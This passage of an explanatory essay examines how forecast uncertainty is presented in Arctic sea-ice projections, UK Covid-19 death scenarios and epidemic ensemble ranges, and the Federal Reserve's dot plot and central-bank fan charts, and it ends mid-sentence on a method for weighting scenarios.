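The probability for a period also changes as the period moves. A year earlier, WMO (2025) gave an 86% chance of at least one year above 1.5 °C in 2025–2029. The chance rose to 91% for 2026–2030 partly because the new period drops 2025 and adds 2030, which will probably be warmer, so scientists may not have changed their estimates for any particular year.

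By November 2026 there was a forecast for a single year. Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) reports that conclusion from Copernicus, the European Union's climate monitor. If Copernicus is right, WMO's event, at least one year above 1.5 °C in 2026–2030, has happened in the first year. Its probability is then practically 100%, but that gives little information about 2029.

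Even a forecast for one year needs an exact definition of the event. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, expects 2026 to be about 1.52 °C above pre-industrial levels and gives it a 67% chance of beating 2024's record, averaged over six temperature datasets. For individual datasets, the chance ranges from under 20% to 97%. For 2027, after a record El Niño, Hausfather estimates about 1.7 °C and a 96% chance of a new record.

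### What the share of runs leaves out

The share of runs is a fair probability only if reality behaves like another run. A small error shared by all the runs can distort that probability, as WMO's 1.5 °C outlook shows. Its 250 runs give temperatures relative to 1991–2020, and WMO adds 0.88 °C to all of them to convert to the 1850–1900 baseline. Thermometers were sparse in the 19th century, so the right number could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.99 °C. With the lowest value, the rough chance of exceeding 1.5 °C in a given year drops from 70% to under 40%, and with the highest it rises to nearly 90%.

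Suppose the ten invented runs all start with 0.3 million km² too much ice and lose 0.1 million km² a year. Each run then crosses the ice-free threshold three years late, and correcting for this raises the share that have crossed by 2035 from 30% to 60%. Sea ice models often have a larger starting error. The older models in *Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic* had, on average, about 1 million km² too much September ice in 2019 compared with the fitted trend.

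Heuzé and Jahn deal with much of this by starting every run from the same ice area. But ice of the same area can be thicker in one model than in another, and thick ice takes longer to melt. The rest of a model's climate can also be wrong. In the two fast runs from the Canadian model CanESM5, the ice-free day came four and six years after the ice area reached its 2023 level, at 2.3 and 2.5 °C of global warming. That model apparently still had as much ice as the real Arctic of 2023 in a much warmer world, so its next few years are probably not a good guide to ours.

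The countdown also begins in the last year at or above the 2023 level, which nobody can recognise at the time. A run might first reach the 2023 level in 2023, climb back above it several times until 2031, and have its first ice-free day in 2040. Heuzé and Jahn would count nine years, but people who started waiting in 2023 would have waited seventeen. Heuzé and Jahn acknowledge that the real countdown may start later. The shares in the first table are too high for someone who doesn't know whether it has started.

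A simple count of the runs also gives one German model, MPI-ESM1-2-LR, more weight than the other ten models combined, because 205 of the 366 runs came from it.

| Model | Runs | Ice-free within 6 years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI-ESM1-2-LR | 205 | 2 | 1% |
| CanESM5 | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| ACCESS-CM2 | 39 | 2 | 5% |
| EC-Earth3 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Seven other models | 40 | 0 | 0% |

A forecaster can give every model the same weight by calculating each model's share first and then averaging the 11 shares. This raises the chance of a crossing within six years from 2.5% to 3.5%. The higher figure isn't clearly better, because more than three-quarters of it comes from EC-Earth3, and that model's three fast runs out of ten are compatible with a true share from 7% to 65%. Equal weights also treat the models as independent, though they share code and assumptions. A sensible chart would show the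 staircase under both weightings, with a separate pair for each emissions path, so readers could see how much the weighting matters.

If the countdown restarts in 2026, an ice-free day by 2030 has to come within four years. Three of the 366 runs (0.8%) are that fast, and weighting the models equally gives 1.3%. The unknown starting year is a reason to lower the estimate. Errors shared by the models could shift it either way, but climate models have tended to keep too much ice, which is a reason to raise it. One or two percent seems a fair estimate of the chance by 2030.

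## Covid-19 death curves: why weekly ranges hide the peak

In an epidemic, hospitals need to know how high the peak will be as well as when it will come. On 31 October 2020 Boris Johnson, then the UK's Prime Minister, announced a second national lockdown for England at a televised briefing. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed a chart of projected daily deaths in England over the coming winter if policy and behaviour didn't change. Its four curves came from different modelling groups. The highest, from the University of Cambridge and Public Health England, peaked above 4,000 deaths a day, about four times the peak of the first wave.

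### Four curves from mid-October

The curves came from members of SPI-M-O, a panel of modellers that advised the government. SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) says the groups ran their models between 9 and 19 October. They wanted to help the government prepare a new "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible winter that hospitals and other services could plan for.

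All four groups started with R, the average number of people each infected person infects, between 1.3 and 1.5. They raised transmission by about 10% over the winter and left out the tiers of local restrictions that began in mid-October. They also assumed that infection gives complete and permanent immunity, so the epidemic peaks as it runs out of people to infect. SPI-M-O warns that the size and timing of the peak are very sensitive to these assumptions. Because all four models shared them, the gaps between the curves can't show what would happen if, for example, people lost their immunity after a few months.

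By the day of the briefing the model runs were 12 to 22 days old, so anyone could compare the start of each curve with actual deaths. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, read the chart's values for 1 November as about 1,000 deaths for the Cambridge curve, 486 for Imperial College London, 266 for the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, and 234 for Warwick. Actual deaths were averaging just over 200 a day.

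Cambridge's modellers had also been lowering their regular short-term forecasts. On 12 October they forecast 588 deaths for 30 October, and on 21 October they forecast 324 for 31 October. By 28 October they expected only 241 on 5 November. So when the government showed the old curve, it had a much better estimate from the same university.

The tiers explain little of the gap. They began on 14 October in most places, and SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections and model descriptions* (2020) says a new policy takes three to four weeks to affect deaths. Most people who died by 1 November had probably caught the virus before the tiers started.

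The Cambridge curve may have had roughly the right shape but started too early. Imperial's Neil Ferguson said in Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown* that hospital admissions were doubling every 17 days. If deaths were growing at the same pace, a curve four times too high was two doublings, or about five weeks, early. Correcting for that would move a December peak into January.

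The chart also gave no range for the four groups combined. Vallance told MPs on 3 November that the groups had agreed on a projection for the next six weeks but not beyond that (Science and Technology Committee, *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020). All four curves were pessimistic by design, and nobody had said how likely such a winter was.

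### The corrected slides

Two other slides, the ones the government had to correct, did have ranges. They showed hospital admissions and deaths over the next six weeks, with a central projection combined from several models and an interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the distribution.

ITV News' *Covid* (2020) reports that the correction lowered the upper end for daily deaths from more than 1,500 to about the first-wave peak of 1,073. The upper end for daily admissions fell from almost 9,000 to just over 6,000. The Independent's *Coronavirus* reports that, according to Downing Street, the ranges had been plotted wrongly and the central projections hadn't changed. The correction didn't affect the chart with the 4,000 deaths.

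A careful reader could have spotted the mistake, because deaths don't become as uncertain overnight as the original slide implied. Chris Dent, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, points out that the slide had real data up to 27 October and then, for the next day, a range whose top was twice its bottom (Dent, in *Improving Covid-19 Data and Evidence Communication*).

Even the corrected ranges were easy to misread, since an outcome should fall outside an interquartile range half the time. SPI-M-O's own document on the six-week projections adds a wider 90% range and plots later outcomes over earlier projections. This display is much better because readers can see how accurate the projections have been.

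The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, objected mainly to the lack of openness. Its *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (2020) notes that the government published the sources for the slides three days after the slides. The government had not shared the data and assumptions behind the reasonable worst case, which the Prime Minister had mentioned at the briefing. Ed Humpherson, the regulator's head, wrote to Vallance on 5 November asking governments to publish a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions whenever they refer to it in public (Humpherson, 2020, in *Transparency of data related to COVID-19*).

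In *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, Vallance replied that the government's scientific advisory group had already published more than 400 items on the pandemic, and that some delays arose because the Government Office for Science didn't own the data.

### Were they only scenarios?

The modellers defended the curves by saying they were never meant as forecasts. The slide, published in the UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020), was labelled "THESE ARE SCENARIOS - NOT PREDICTIONS OR FORECASTS". Ferguson explained that the groups had assumed the tiers would have minimal effect because a worst case is supposed to be pessimistic. Vallance said he had told viewers to concentrate on the six-week projections, and apologised if the slides were confusing.

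A good defence of the peaks is that they were worst cases. People draw up a worst case to prepare for it or prevent it, so it isn't wrong just because it doesn't happen. England also went into lockdown on 5 November, and nobody can observe the winter that would have followed without one. According to the BBC, UK deaths by death certificate peaked at 1,490 on 19 January 2021. That was after a lockdown and the arrival of a more infectious variant, so it is weak evidence of whether 4,000 deaths a day was a reasonable worst case for England in October.

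The defence that the curves were only scenarios is much weaker for their first few weeks. The assumption of no new measures had hardly begun to matter for deaths by 1 November, yet the Cambridge curve was more than four times too high. Vallance acknowledged that two of the four curves were above the real data, but he rejected an MP's suggestion that the Cambridge model was discredited.

Caveats also do little to change how people read a chart. Dent argues that people will take a single scenario as a prediction whatever the presenter says, and recommends showing an optimistic one beside it. The October chart had four scenarios, but none was optimistic. In the Science and Technology Committee transcript, one MP says that most people who saw a graph with 4,000 deaths a day on it would remember that number. Another found it confusing that one slide suggested two to four times as many deaths as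 in the first wave, while the next showed hospital admissions only about 25% higher.

### Ranges computed week by week

If the government had run each model many times and shaded the middle of the results in the usual way, the shading could have hidden the peak. Forecasters generally take one date at a time, sort the runs by their value on that date, and mark certain percentiles, such as the 25th and 75th. Joining these percentiles across dates gives a pointwise range.

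Suppose five runs of an epidemic model all have the same shape and peak at 1,000 deaths a week, but each in a different week. The table shows deaths in those five weeks.

| | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 8 | Week 10 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1,000 | 250 | 60 | 15 | 5 |
| Run B | 250 | 1,000 | 250 | 60 | 15 |
| Run C | 60 | 250 | 1,000 | 250 | 60 |
| Run D | 15 | 60 | 250 | 1,000 | 250 |
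| Run E | 5 | 15 | 60 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Median | 60 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 60 |
| Top of the 50% range | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

In each of these weeks, one run is at 1,000 deaths and the other four are below 300, so the median and the top of the 50% range both stay below 300. A hospital that prepared for 250 deaths a week would be overwhelmed in all five runs.

The percentiles are correct, and the chance of 1,000 deaths in week 8 is only one in five. But the hospital needs to know the chance of 1,000 deaths in at least one week, which is 100%. Forecasters can find this only by counting the runs that reach 1,000 deaths in at least one week, just as they count the runs with at least one year above 1.5 °C.

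Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, make the same argument with an imaginary island called Transmithaca. Its epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive, so their runs differ only in the starting date. Summarizing the runs separately for each date suggests that 2,000 to 3,000 people will be infected at the peak, but every run peaks above 4,000.

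A pointwise range hides more of the peak when the peak is short compared with the uncertainty about its date. Suppose every run stays above some high level for w weeks, and the peaks are spread evenly over a longer period of T weeks. In a typical week, about w/T of the runs are above that level. The median reaches the level only if w/T is at least 50%, the top of a 50% range only if it is at least 25%, and the top of a 90% range only if it is at least 5%.

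If each run spends two weeks near its peak and the date of the peak is uncertain by ten weeks, w/T is 20%. The median and the 50% range both miss the peak, but a 90% range includes it. Wider ranges are therefore safer, but they can still mislead, because a reader would probably take the top of a 90% range for an unlikely extreme, when every run in this example reaches that level at some point.

Real epidemic models don't produce identical curves, so Juul and colleagues also examined 500 runs from the official Danish forecasting effort. The runs projected daily hospital admissions from May to October 2020 if Danes stopped social distancing. If the curves never crossed, 25% of the peaks would lie above the 75th percentile for their day. The actual share was 67%. With moderate and best-case assumptions about distancing, the shares were 54% and 38%. The problem is therefore common in practice,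 although these percentages don't measure how far the peaks rose above the range.

Pointwise ranges work well when the curves don't cross. During steady growth, a run that is high this week is usually high next week too, so a range for the next few weeks loses little information. Over a whole winter, the ranges tend to hide the peak because some runs are falling while others are still rising.

### Ranges for whole curves

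A curve-wise range is meant to contain whole runs, so it has to be wider than a pointwise range with the same percentage. If deaths in ten successive weeks were independent, a run would stay inside all ten weekly 90% ranges only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Successive weeks in a real epidemic are closely related, so the true figure would be higher, but still usually below 90%.

Juul and colleagues propose the curve box plot, which ranks entire runs from most to least central. Their basic method works as follows:

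1. Give every run a score of zero.
2. Draw some runs at random, for example 50 of the 500.
3. Find the envelope of these runs, which is the area between their lowest and highest values at each date.
4. Add a point to the score of every run in the ensemble that stays inside the envelope the whole time.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 100 times.
6. Take the half of the runs with the highest scores and shade their envelope.

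Because the shaded area contains complete runs, it includes their peaks. Forecasters can also give more points to runs that fit past data better. In another version, they give a run points for each date it is inside the envelope, halving the points for each week further into the future. They can also rank runs by a single feature, such as the height of the peak, and treat the median peak as the most central.

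The choice of ranking method matters, and none is obviously correct. The basic method gives no points to a run that leaves the envelope for even a single day, so it tends to exclude runs with unusual shapes, which may be the ones a planner should worry about. The number of runs drawn each time also affects the result. Juul and colleagues say these trade-offs still need thorough study.

Readers can misinterpret the new range too. If a forecaster ranks the five invented runs by the date of their peak and shades the middle three (B, C and D), the top of the range is 1,000 deaths in weeks 6, 8 and 10. The height of the peak is right, but the chart looks as if deaths might stay at 1,000 for a month. Adding up the top edge over the five weeks in the table gives 3,500 deaths, while no run has more than 1,620.

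It is often better to count the runs in which a particular event happens than to draw a shaded area. Juul and colleagues did this for long periods of pressure on hospitals, counting the runs with at least a given number of new patients a day for at least a given number of consecutive days. In the Danish worst case, the chance of a day with at least 200 new patients was below 50%, and the chance of 40 days in a row with at least 400 was below 1%. A hospital manager can use these numbers directly, though the real epidemic may not behave like another run of the model.

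### What weekly summaries lose

Forecasters can count whole runs only if they have kept them. Many large projects collect forecasts through a hub, which asks teams for results in the same format and combines them. Teams usually submit a set of percentiles for each week, so the hub can't tell which value in week 8 belongs with which value in week 9.

The European Covid-19 Scenario Hub changed this in mid-2022 by asking each team for up to 100 complete runs. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) used these runs in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* to find out what the old format would have lost. They had 5,920 runs of weekly cases or deaths in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, under four scenarios for vaccination and vaccine effectiveness, and they also summarised the runs as 23 percentiles for each week.

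Sherratt and colleagues could estimate from the whole runs how high the peaks would be, when they would come and how many people would fall ill in total. In 10% of the runs, for example, the total was higher than in the preceding year. The weekly percentiles did not give meaningful estimates of any of these.

Adding up weekly medians can understate total deaths. In the earlier table, the five medians add up to 870 deaths, but every run has at least 1,330 in those weeks. Adding up a high percentile for each week can overstate the total, because the sum represents an epidemic that stays unusually bad all year.

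Whole runs also remain useful after their scenario is out of date. Sherratt and colleagues gave more weight to runs that had so far been closer to the real data, whichever scenario they came from, and updated the weights every week. In Spain, this reduced the influence of runs in which case numbers stayed high all winter, which didn't happen.

The weighted forecasts were typically only 1% better than the unweighted ones on a standard score that penalises both wide ranges and missed outcomes. The improvement reached 23% with all 31 weeks of data, but by then most of the period was over. For deaths in Belgium, weights based on 14 to 26 weeks of data made the forecasts worse.

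Sherratt and colleagues caution that they didn't design the hub for this comparison and don't know how many runs are enough. A hundred runs contain only about one example of a 1-in-100 outcome. A team that has run its model 10,000 times could report the percentile for that outcome much more precisely in the old format.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

A hub has to combine several teams' forecasts, and the method can matter more than the format. *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, a guide from January 2026, compares the two usual methods. A hub can average the probabilities that the models assign to each outcome, which statisticians call a linear pool, or it can average the models' quantiles, for example by averaging their 95th percentiles.

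Suppose model A forecasts 1,000 deaths next month and model B forecasts 2,000, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 100. Averaging the quantiles gives a normal distribution around 1,500 with the same standard deviation, so the 90% range is about 1,340 to 1,660. Both models give that range a tiny probability. A linear pool, which averages the probabilities instead, gives a 90% range of about 870 to 2,130. This includes both forecasts, but also the death counts between them that are very unlikely under either model.

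Both methods give the same mean, but the variance of the linear pool is

Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

where wᵢ is the weight of model i, μᵢ and σᵢ² are its mean and variance, and μ is the overall mean. The first sum is the uncertainty within the models, and the second is the disagreement between them. In the example they are 10,000 and 250,000, so the pooled standard deviation is about 510. The variance from averaging quantiles is never larger than that of the linear pool, and here it is only 10,000.

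A chart with one central line per model shows how much the models disagree but not the uncertainty within each model. Averaging the models' quantiles reflects the uncertainty within each model but little of the disagreement between them. A linear pool, which averages the models' probability distributions, includes both, but not any error the models share.

Averaging quantiles makes sense if the models are imperfect estimates of the same distribution and differ mostly by chance, because the average then cancels some of the noise. If they represent different views of how the disease spreads, their disagreement is part of the uncertainty and a linear pool is better. But when each team's ranges are already well calibrated, including the disagreement tends to make the linear pool too wide, so its ranges contain the outcome too often. If the teams are overconfident, as forecasters often are, the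 extra width helps.

Using results from the European hub, Sherratt and colleagues compared pooling the runs with a version of quantile averaging that takes the median of the models' values at each quantile. The two methods gave similar central estimates but could give very different ranges. For Spain, the top of the 98% range averaged 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people with pooling and 173 with the median.

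Spain had three models, so the median upper limit was the middle of the three. If two models have low upper limits, the median is low however high the third one is. A planner who saw only the median would not learn that one team considered a very large wave possible.

A linear pool built from the weekly percentiles gave almost the same result as the collection of whole runs, so the gap came from the method of combining the models. The higher figure wasn't necessarily better calibrated. Sherratt and colleagues didn't score the two methods against each other, and the highest Spanish runs turned out to be wrong. One winter is too little evidence to show whether a 1-in-100 upper limit was in the right place.

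### How the US hub's ranges did

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had many more outcomes to check. The hub and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began collecting forecasts of deaths in April 2020 and of cases that July (*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*). Researchers can measure the coverage of these forecasts by comparing them with what happened, as hurricane forecasters do.

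*Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* checked forecasts of total deaths one week ahead. About 2.5% of outcomes should fall above a 95% range and 2.5% below it. The hub's combined forecast did especially well by this measure in May and June 2020. Coverage was worse from August to December, when most of the models' ranges were often unreliable.

So a hub's ranges can be well calibrated for two months and then get worse. Deaths a week ahead are also about the easiest to forecast. Most of the people who will die of Covid-19 within two weeks are already infected, so the forecast depends little on what governments or the public do next. Good coverage at one week would be almost no evidence that a range for a peak two months away is reliable. Sherratt and colleagues say that epidemic forecasts are usually reliable for a few generations of transmission at best, which for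 Covid-19 means a few weeks.

### Forecasting the peak itself

The January 2026 guide calls multi-model ensembles the "gold standard" for real-time forecasting in public health. Forecasters now use them to predict weekly numbers, the total burden of a season, and the timing and size of its peak. Predicting the peak directly avoids the problem that Juul and colleagues described. Each team finds the peak of every run and then summarises those peaks, so they aren't flattened by averaging the runs date by date.

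This is simpler than collecting whole runs, but it works only for questions the hub asked in advance. If a hospital later wants to know how long admissions will stay above its capacity, the hub needs the runs. Separate ranges for the size and date of the peak also don't show whether early peaks tend to be higher, which would matter to anyone deciding how quickly to add beds.

For the five invented runs, a forecaster could replace the misleading median with a statement that deaths will peak at about 1,000 a week, some time between week 4 and week 12. The weekly range would still help a manager decide how many staff can take leave in week 8.

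## The Federal Reserve's dot plot: disagreement is not uncertainty

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, publishes a chart called the dot plot every March, June, September and December. Up to 19 policymakers each mark the interest rate they think appropriate at the end of the current year and of each of the next few years. The dots are anonymous and have no ranges around them. Investors usually look at the median for each year.

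Each dot in the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021) marks the interest rate that an official considers most likely to bring about good results, given that official's own view of the economy, so it isn't quite a forecast. Two dots can differ because the officials expect different inflation, or because they would respond differently to the same inflation. An official who is nearly sure that 1% will be right and one who thinks anything from zero to 3% is plausible could both put their dots at 1%.

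### What disagreement measures

Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) distinguished disagreement from uncertainty in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*. They used a survey that asks economists for a single best forecast and for the probabilities of different outcomes. Disagreement is how far apart the best forecasts are, and uncertainty is how widely each economist spreads the probabilities. Zarnowitz and Lambros found that disagreement tended to understate the uncertainty that the same economists reported.

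Disagreement can still help gauge uncertainty. In *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, Giordani and Söderlind (2003) found it a better proxy for inflation uncertainty than earlier work had suggested. Lahiri and Sheng (2010) explain why results vary in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*. In their model, uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variance of future shocks common to all forecasts, the same form as the earlier sum of spread and shared error. Disagreement and uncertainty therefore rise and fall together when that variance is stable, but disagreement can be a poor guide when the economy becomes more volatile or the forecast looks further ahead.

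Fed officials also have more reason to agree than most forecasters do. They receive the same staff forecast before each meeting and discuss the economy together for two days, so their dots are far from independent.

### The dots of December 2021

In December 2021 the Fed's rate was close to zero and inflation was rising. Ten of the 18 officials marked 0.875% for the end of 2022, one marked 0.375%, five marked 0.625% and two marked 1.125%. Fortune (2021) reported that officials, according to their median, expected three quarter-point increases in 2022. The Fed raised the rate by 4.25 percentage points that year, or seventeen quarter-point increases.

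The same release included a 70% range based on how wrong various government and private forecasters had been over the previous 20 years. The table compares the dots and that range with the midpoint of the Fed's actual target at the end of each year.

| End of year | Lowest to highest dot | Median dot | 70% range from past errors | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.9% | 0–2.4% | 4.4% |
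| 2023 | 1.1–2.1% | 1.6% | 0–3.7% | 5.4% |
| 2024 | 1.9–3.1% | 2.1% | 0–4.6% | 4.4% |

The dots for 2022 had a standard deviation of about 0.19 percentage points, while the typical past error for forecasts made that far ahead was 1.5 points, about eight times as large. If each official had attached a standard deviation of 1.5 points to their dot, adding the disagreement between them would have raised the total standard deviation only from 1.50 to 1.51. If errors were normally distributed and as large as in the past, the rate had only about a one-in-five chance of ending the year within the range of the dots.

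In September 2021 the highest dot for the end of 2022 was 0.625%. Three months later, 12 of the 18 officials projected a higher rate than that. Anyone who took the spread of the September dots as the full range of uncertainty would have been surprised by the officials' own new projections before 2022 began.

The range based on past errors did better, but it still missed in 2022 and 2023. A 70% range should miss three times in ten, and one surge of inflation caused both misses, so they are weak evidence about calibration in general. But the 2022 miss was 2.3 times the typical error, which should happen only about one time in 50 if errors are normally distributed. The range used errors from 2001–2020, when inflation was mostly low and interest rates were near zero for years at a time, so it was a poor guide to what came next.

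The release did contain a warning that the range might be too narrow. The Fed asks officials how the uncertainty of their projections compares with the past 20 years. In December 2021 all 18 answered "higher" for inflation, and 15 thought inflation was more likely to exceed their projections than to fall short. Their dots for 2022 were within three-quarters of a point of each other even though all of them were unusually unsure about inflation.

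Officials who agree closely are sometimes right. *Recommended Changes to the Summary of Economic Projections* (Meade, 2020), a Fed staff memo, reproduces the September 2020 projections. Every official marked 0.1% for the end of 2021, and the rate was 0.1%. For the end of 2022 the dots ran from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the rate was 4.4%. The officials agreed closely on both years, so the spread of the dots was almost no help in telling which projection would fail.

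### The charts that few people notice

The Fed publishes several other exhibits on uncertainty. A table lists typical past forecast errors for growth, unemployment, inflation and short-term interest rates. In the December 2021 table, the typical error for interest rates was 0.1 percentage points for 2021, 1.5 for 2022, 2.1 for 2023 and 2.5 for 2024. Fan charts apply these errors to the officials' median projections to show a range that widens with time. The chart for interest rates stops at zero, so its shaded range can have less than a 70% chance of containing the actual rate.

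Bar charts show how many officials consider uncertainty higher or lower than usual, and whether they see the risks as mainly up or down. Two further charts track these answers since 2007. For uncertainty, they plot

(number answering "higher" − number answering "lower") / number of officials

which was 1 for inflation in December 2021. This is a simple way to show changes in uncertainty that an average of past errors can't capture, although it doesn't say how much wider a range should be.

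Until late 2020, the Fed released the fan charts and the answers on uncertainty three weeks after the dots. Meade wrote that journalists and investors seemed largely to ignore them, while the dot plot, which "conveys no information about the uncertainty and risk considerations", got a great deal of attention. Between March and June 2019, the number of officials who saw mainly downside risks to growth jumped from 4 to 14. That increase would have supported the message of the Fed's June statement, but the public couldn't see it when the statement came out.

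The memo recommended releasing everything together, and the Fed began doing so in December 2020. Meade also hoped that releasing the fan charts earlier would help people see that the dots are close together compared with typical forecast errors. The Fed makes the same point in the text accompanying its projections. But readers still have to compare two separate charts to see this, and the December 2021 release was still reported as three rate increases.

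The Fed could draw the dots and the range on the same axes. For the end of 2022, readers would have seen a small cluster around 0.9% inside a band from zero to 2.4%, and a note could have added that all 18 officials considered inflation unusually uncertain. The dots are officials' views of appropriate policy, and those views change when the economy surprises them, so a range based on past forecast errors gives a rough idea of how far the dots could move. The Fed itself says the range and the dots are not strictly consistent.

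### The missing dot

At the end of his first meeting as Fed chair, in June 2026, Kevin Warsh announced that he had submitted no projections. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026), he explained that a dot was "not helpful in the conduct of policy". He encouraged the other officials to keep submitting theirs, and FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026) confirms that the release covered 18 of the 19 officials.

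Warsh said those 18 had submitted their dots in pencil, "with the big erasers", and that many of them lacked conviction. Each dot marked the scenario they considered most likely, even if they gave it less than a 50% chance. But a reporter at the same press conference said markets had taken nine dots above the current rate as guidance about what the Fed would do.

The median was especially misleading that day. Nine officials wanted the rate at the end of 2026 to be at or below its current level (a midpoint of 3.625%), and nine wanted it higher. The published median was 3.8%. Officials generally mark rates a quarter of a point apart, so this was probably the average of 3.625% and 3.875%, a rate nobody had chosen. A nineteenth dot would have moved the median down or up, and the headline would have been either no change or an increase, even if the other 18 officials' views had stayed the same.

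Warsh also set up a task force to review the Fed's communications, including the dots, and expected it to finish by the end of the year. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, took the missing dot as a sign of big changes to come. According to Halaschak (2026), in *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards*, the new task forces have members ranging from academics to chief executives, and Fed staff support them. Warsh submitted no dot in September either. The review was still under way on 30 November, according to 金融界's *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测* (2026, in Chinese).

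One argument for dropping the chart is the Fed's poor forecasting record. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks the dots are probably more trouble than they're worth. Warsh makes the subtler argument that policymakers learn about the economy from market prices, but those prices contain little new information if investors merely copy what the Fed has said. Agreement between markets and the Fed then proves very little, much like agreement between climate models that share code.

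However, the dots' poor record is a better reason to publish their errors than to stop publishing the dots. Without the dots, investors would still guess where rates were going, and they might have as little sense of the uncertainty as before.

Jon Hilsenrath, a visiting scholar at Duke University, has proposed keeping the projections but changing their dates. The March and September projections are both for the end of the same year, which is nine months away in March but only three in September. Hilsenrath thinks that by September investors tend to read the year-end rate as a promise, and that officials tend to bunch their decisions before the end of the year. About two-thirds of 39 major policy turning points since 2007 came in the last months of the year. Some of that is probably coincidence, because the worst of the 2008 financial crisis came in the autumn.

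Under Hilsenrath's plan, every projection would be for 12 months ahead. The typical error would then be similar each time, making it easier to put a range on the chart and check how often the outcome fell within it.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England, by contrast, began publishing fan charts for inflation in 1996, with bands based on past errors and its policymakers' judgement. Many other central banks copied them. But in 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and advised it to drop the charts.

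Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, summarise Bernanke's criticisms that the charts were hard to interpret and didn't convey the reasons behind the risks. A band can show that inflation might reach 5% without showing whether the cause would be an energy shock or rising wages, and the right policy could differ between the two. Bernanke recommended scenarios instead, which are worked-out stories about how the economy might develop.

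The Bank has largely followed this advice. It began publishing scenarios regularly in November 2025. In April 2026, when conflict in the Middle East made energy prices very uncertain, it replaced its central forecast with three scenarios. Its November 2026 report had a central forecast and two alternatives, according to 金融界. The Bank's public data still include the fan charts, but these now rely only on past forecast errors, without the policymakers' judgement.

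Other central banks have also moved towards scenarios. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada published two scenarios, without probabilities, because it thought US trade policy was too uncertain for a single forecast. Adrian and colleagues cite a survey of 25 central banks in which the share using scenarios rose from about 25% before the pandemic to about 45% in 2025.

Scenarios show how a bad outcome could happen and let policymakers plan a response. But a chart of three scenarios still has no uncertainty range, and readers may treat the outer lines as limits. Policymakers who see a bad scenario will also ask how likely it is, which they can't learn from the scenario itself.

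### Can a range express deep uncertainty?

Some uncertainty may not fit into a range. Adrian and colleagues use "deep uncertainty" for situations where decision-makers can't agree on the right model, which outcomes matter or how likely those outcomes are. The statistician Ben Recht goes further in *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (2026), arguing that most uncertainty cannot be quantified and that error bars are a narrow way to think about the rest.

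Recht points out that forecasters can make a prediction interval only by calculating it from a model's assumptions, running many simulations, or using past errors. Each method depends on a chain of modelling choices that nobody can fully verify, and the interval doesn't include the uncertainty about those choices. Recht also doubts that intervals for economic growth change many policy decisions, and suspects that forecasters like them partly because a probabilistic forecast can't be proved wrong. People would rather know what to do if the forecast fails.

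The Fed's December 2021 dots support part of this argument. Recht jokes that a good engineer would double the error bars. Doubling the Fed's typical error would have raised the top of its range for 2022 from 2.4% to 3.9%, still below the actual rate of 4.4%. A plan for what to do if inflation stayed high might have been more useful than either range.

But forecasters can check the calibration of their ranges over many forecasts, and a range can also change a decision. Suppose someone in December 2021 had a $300,000 loan whose interest rate moved with the Fed's. The highest dot implied that a year's interest would rise by $3,000 by the end of 2022. The top of the 70% range implied an increase of nearly $7,000, which could have been enough to make a fixed rate attractive. The actual increase was $12,750, so the range was too narrow, but it still gave a much better warning than the dots.

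In *Communicating Uncertainty in Policy Analysis*, the paper Recht was responding to, the economist Charles Manski argues for putting numbers on uncertainty. He criticises governments for publishing forecasts as single figures. One example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed US laws. Manski suggested it could have given the 10th and 90th percentiles for a 2017 health care bill, or drawn a fan chart like the Bank of England's.

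Recht replies that only a couple of the many sources of uncertainty on Manski's list can be expressed as numbers. That is a good reason to describe the others in words, but it doesn't justify leaving out the ones that forecasters can measure. The case for leaving out a range is strongest when nobody has a relevant record or any basis for a judgement, which isn't true of interest rates a year ahead.

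### Putting weights on scenarios

Adrian and colleagues try to combine scenarios with probabilities. They start with a reference distribution, a best estimate of how likely each outcome is, which can come from a statistical model, a survey or expert judgement. They then treat each scenario as its own distribution and look for the mixture of scenarios closest to the reference.

A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose the central forecast gives a 5% chance that the economy shrinks next year, a recession scenario gives 65%, and the reference distribution gives 20%. With a weight w on the recession scenario, the mixture gives

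5% × (1 − w) + 65% × w

which equals 20% when w is 25%. If the reference gave only 8%, the weight would be 5%.

The full method matches the whole distribution. If f is the mixture and p is the reference, Adrian and colleagues choose the weights mainly to maximise

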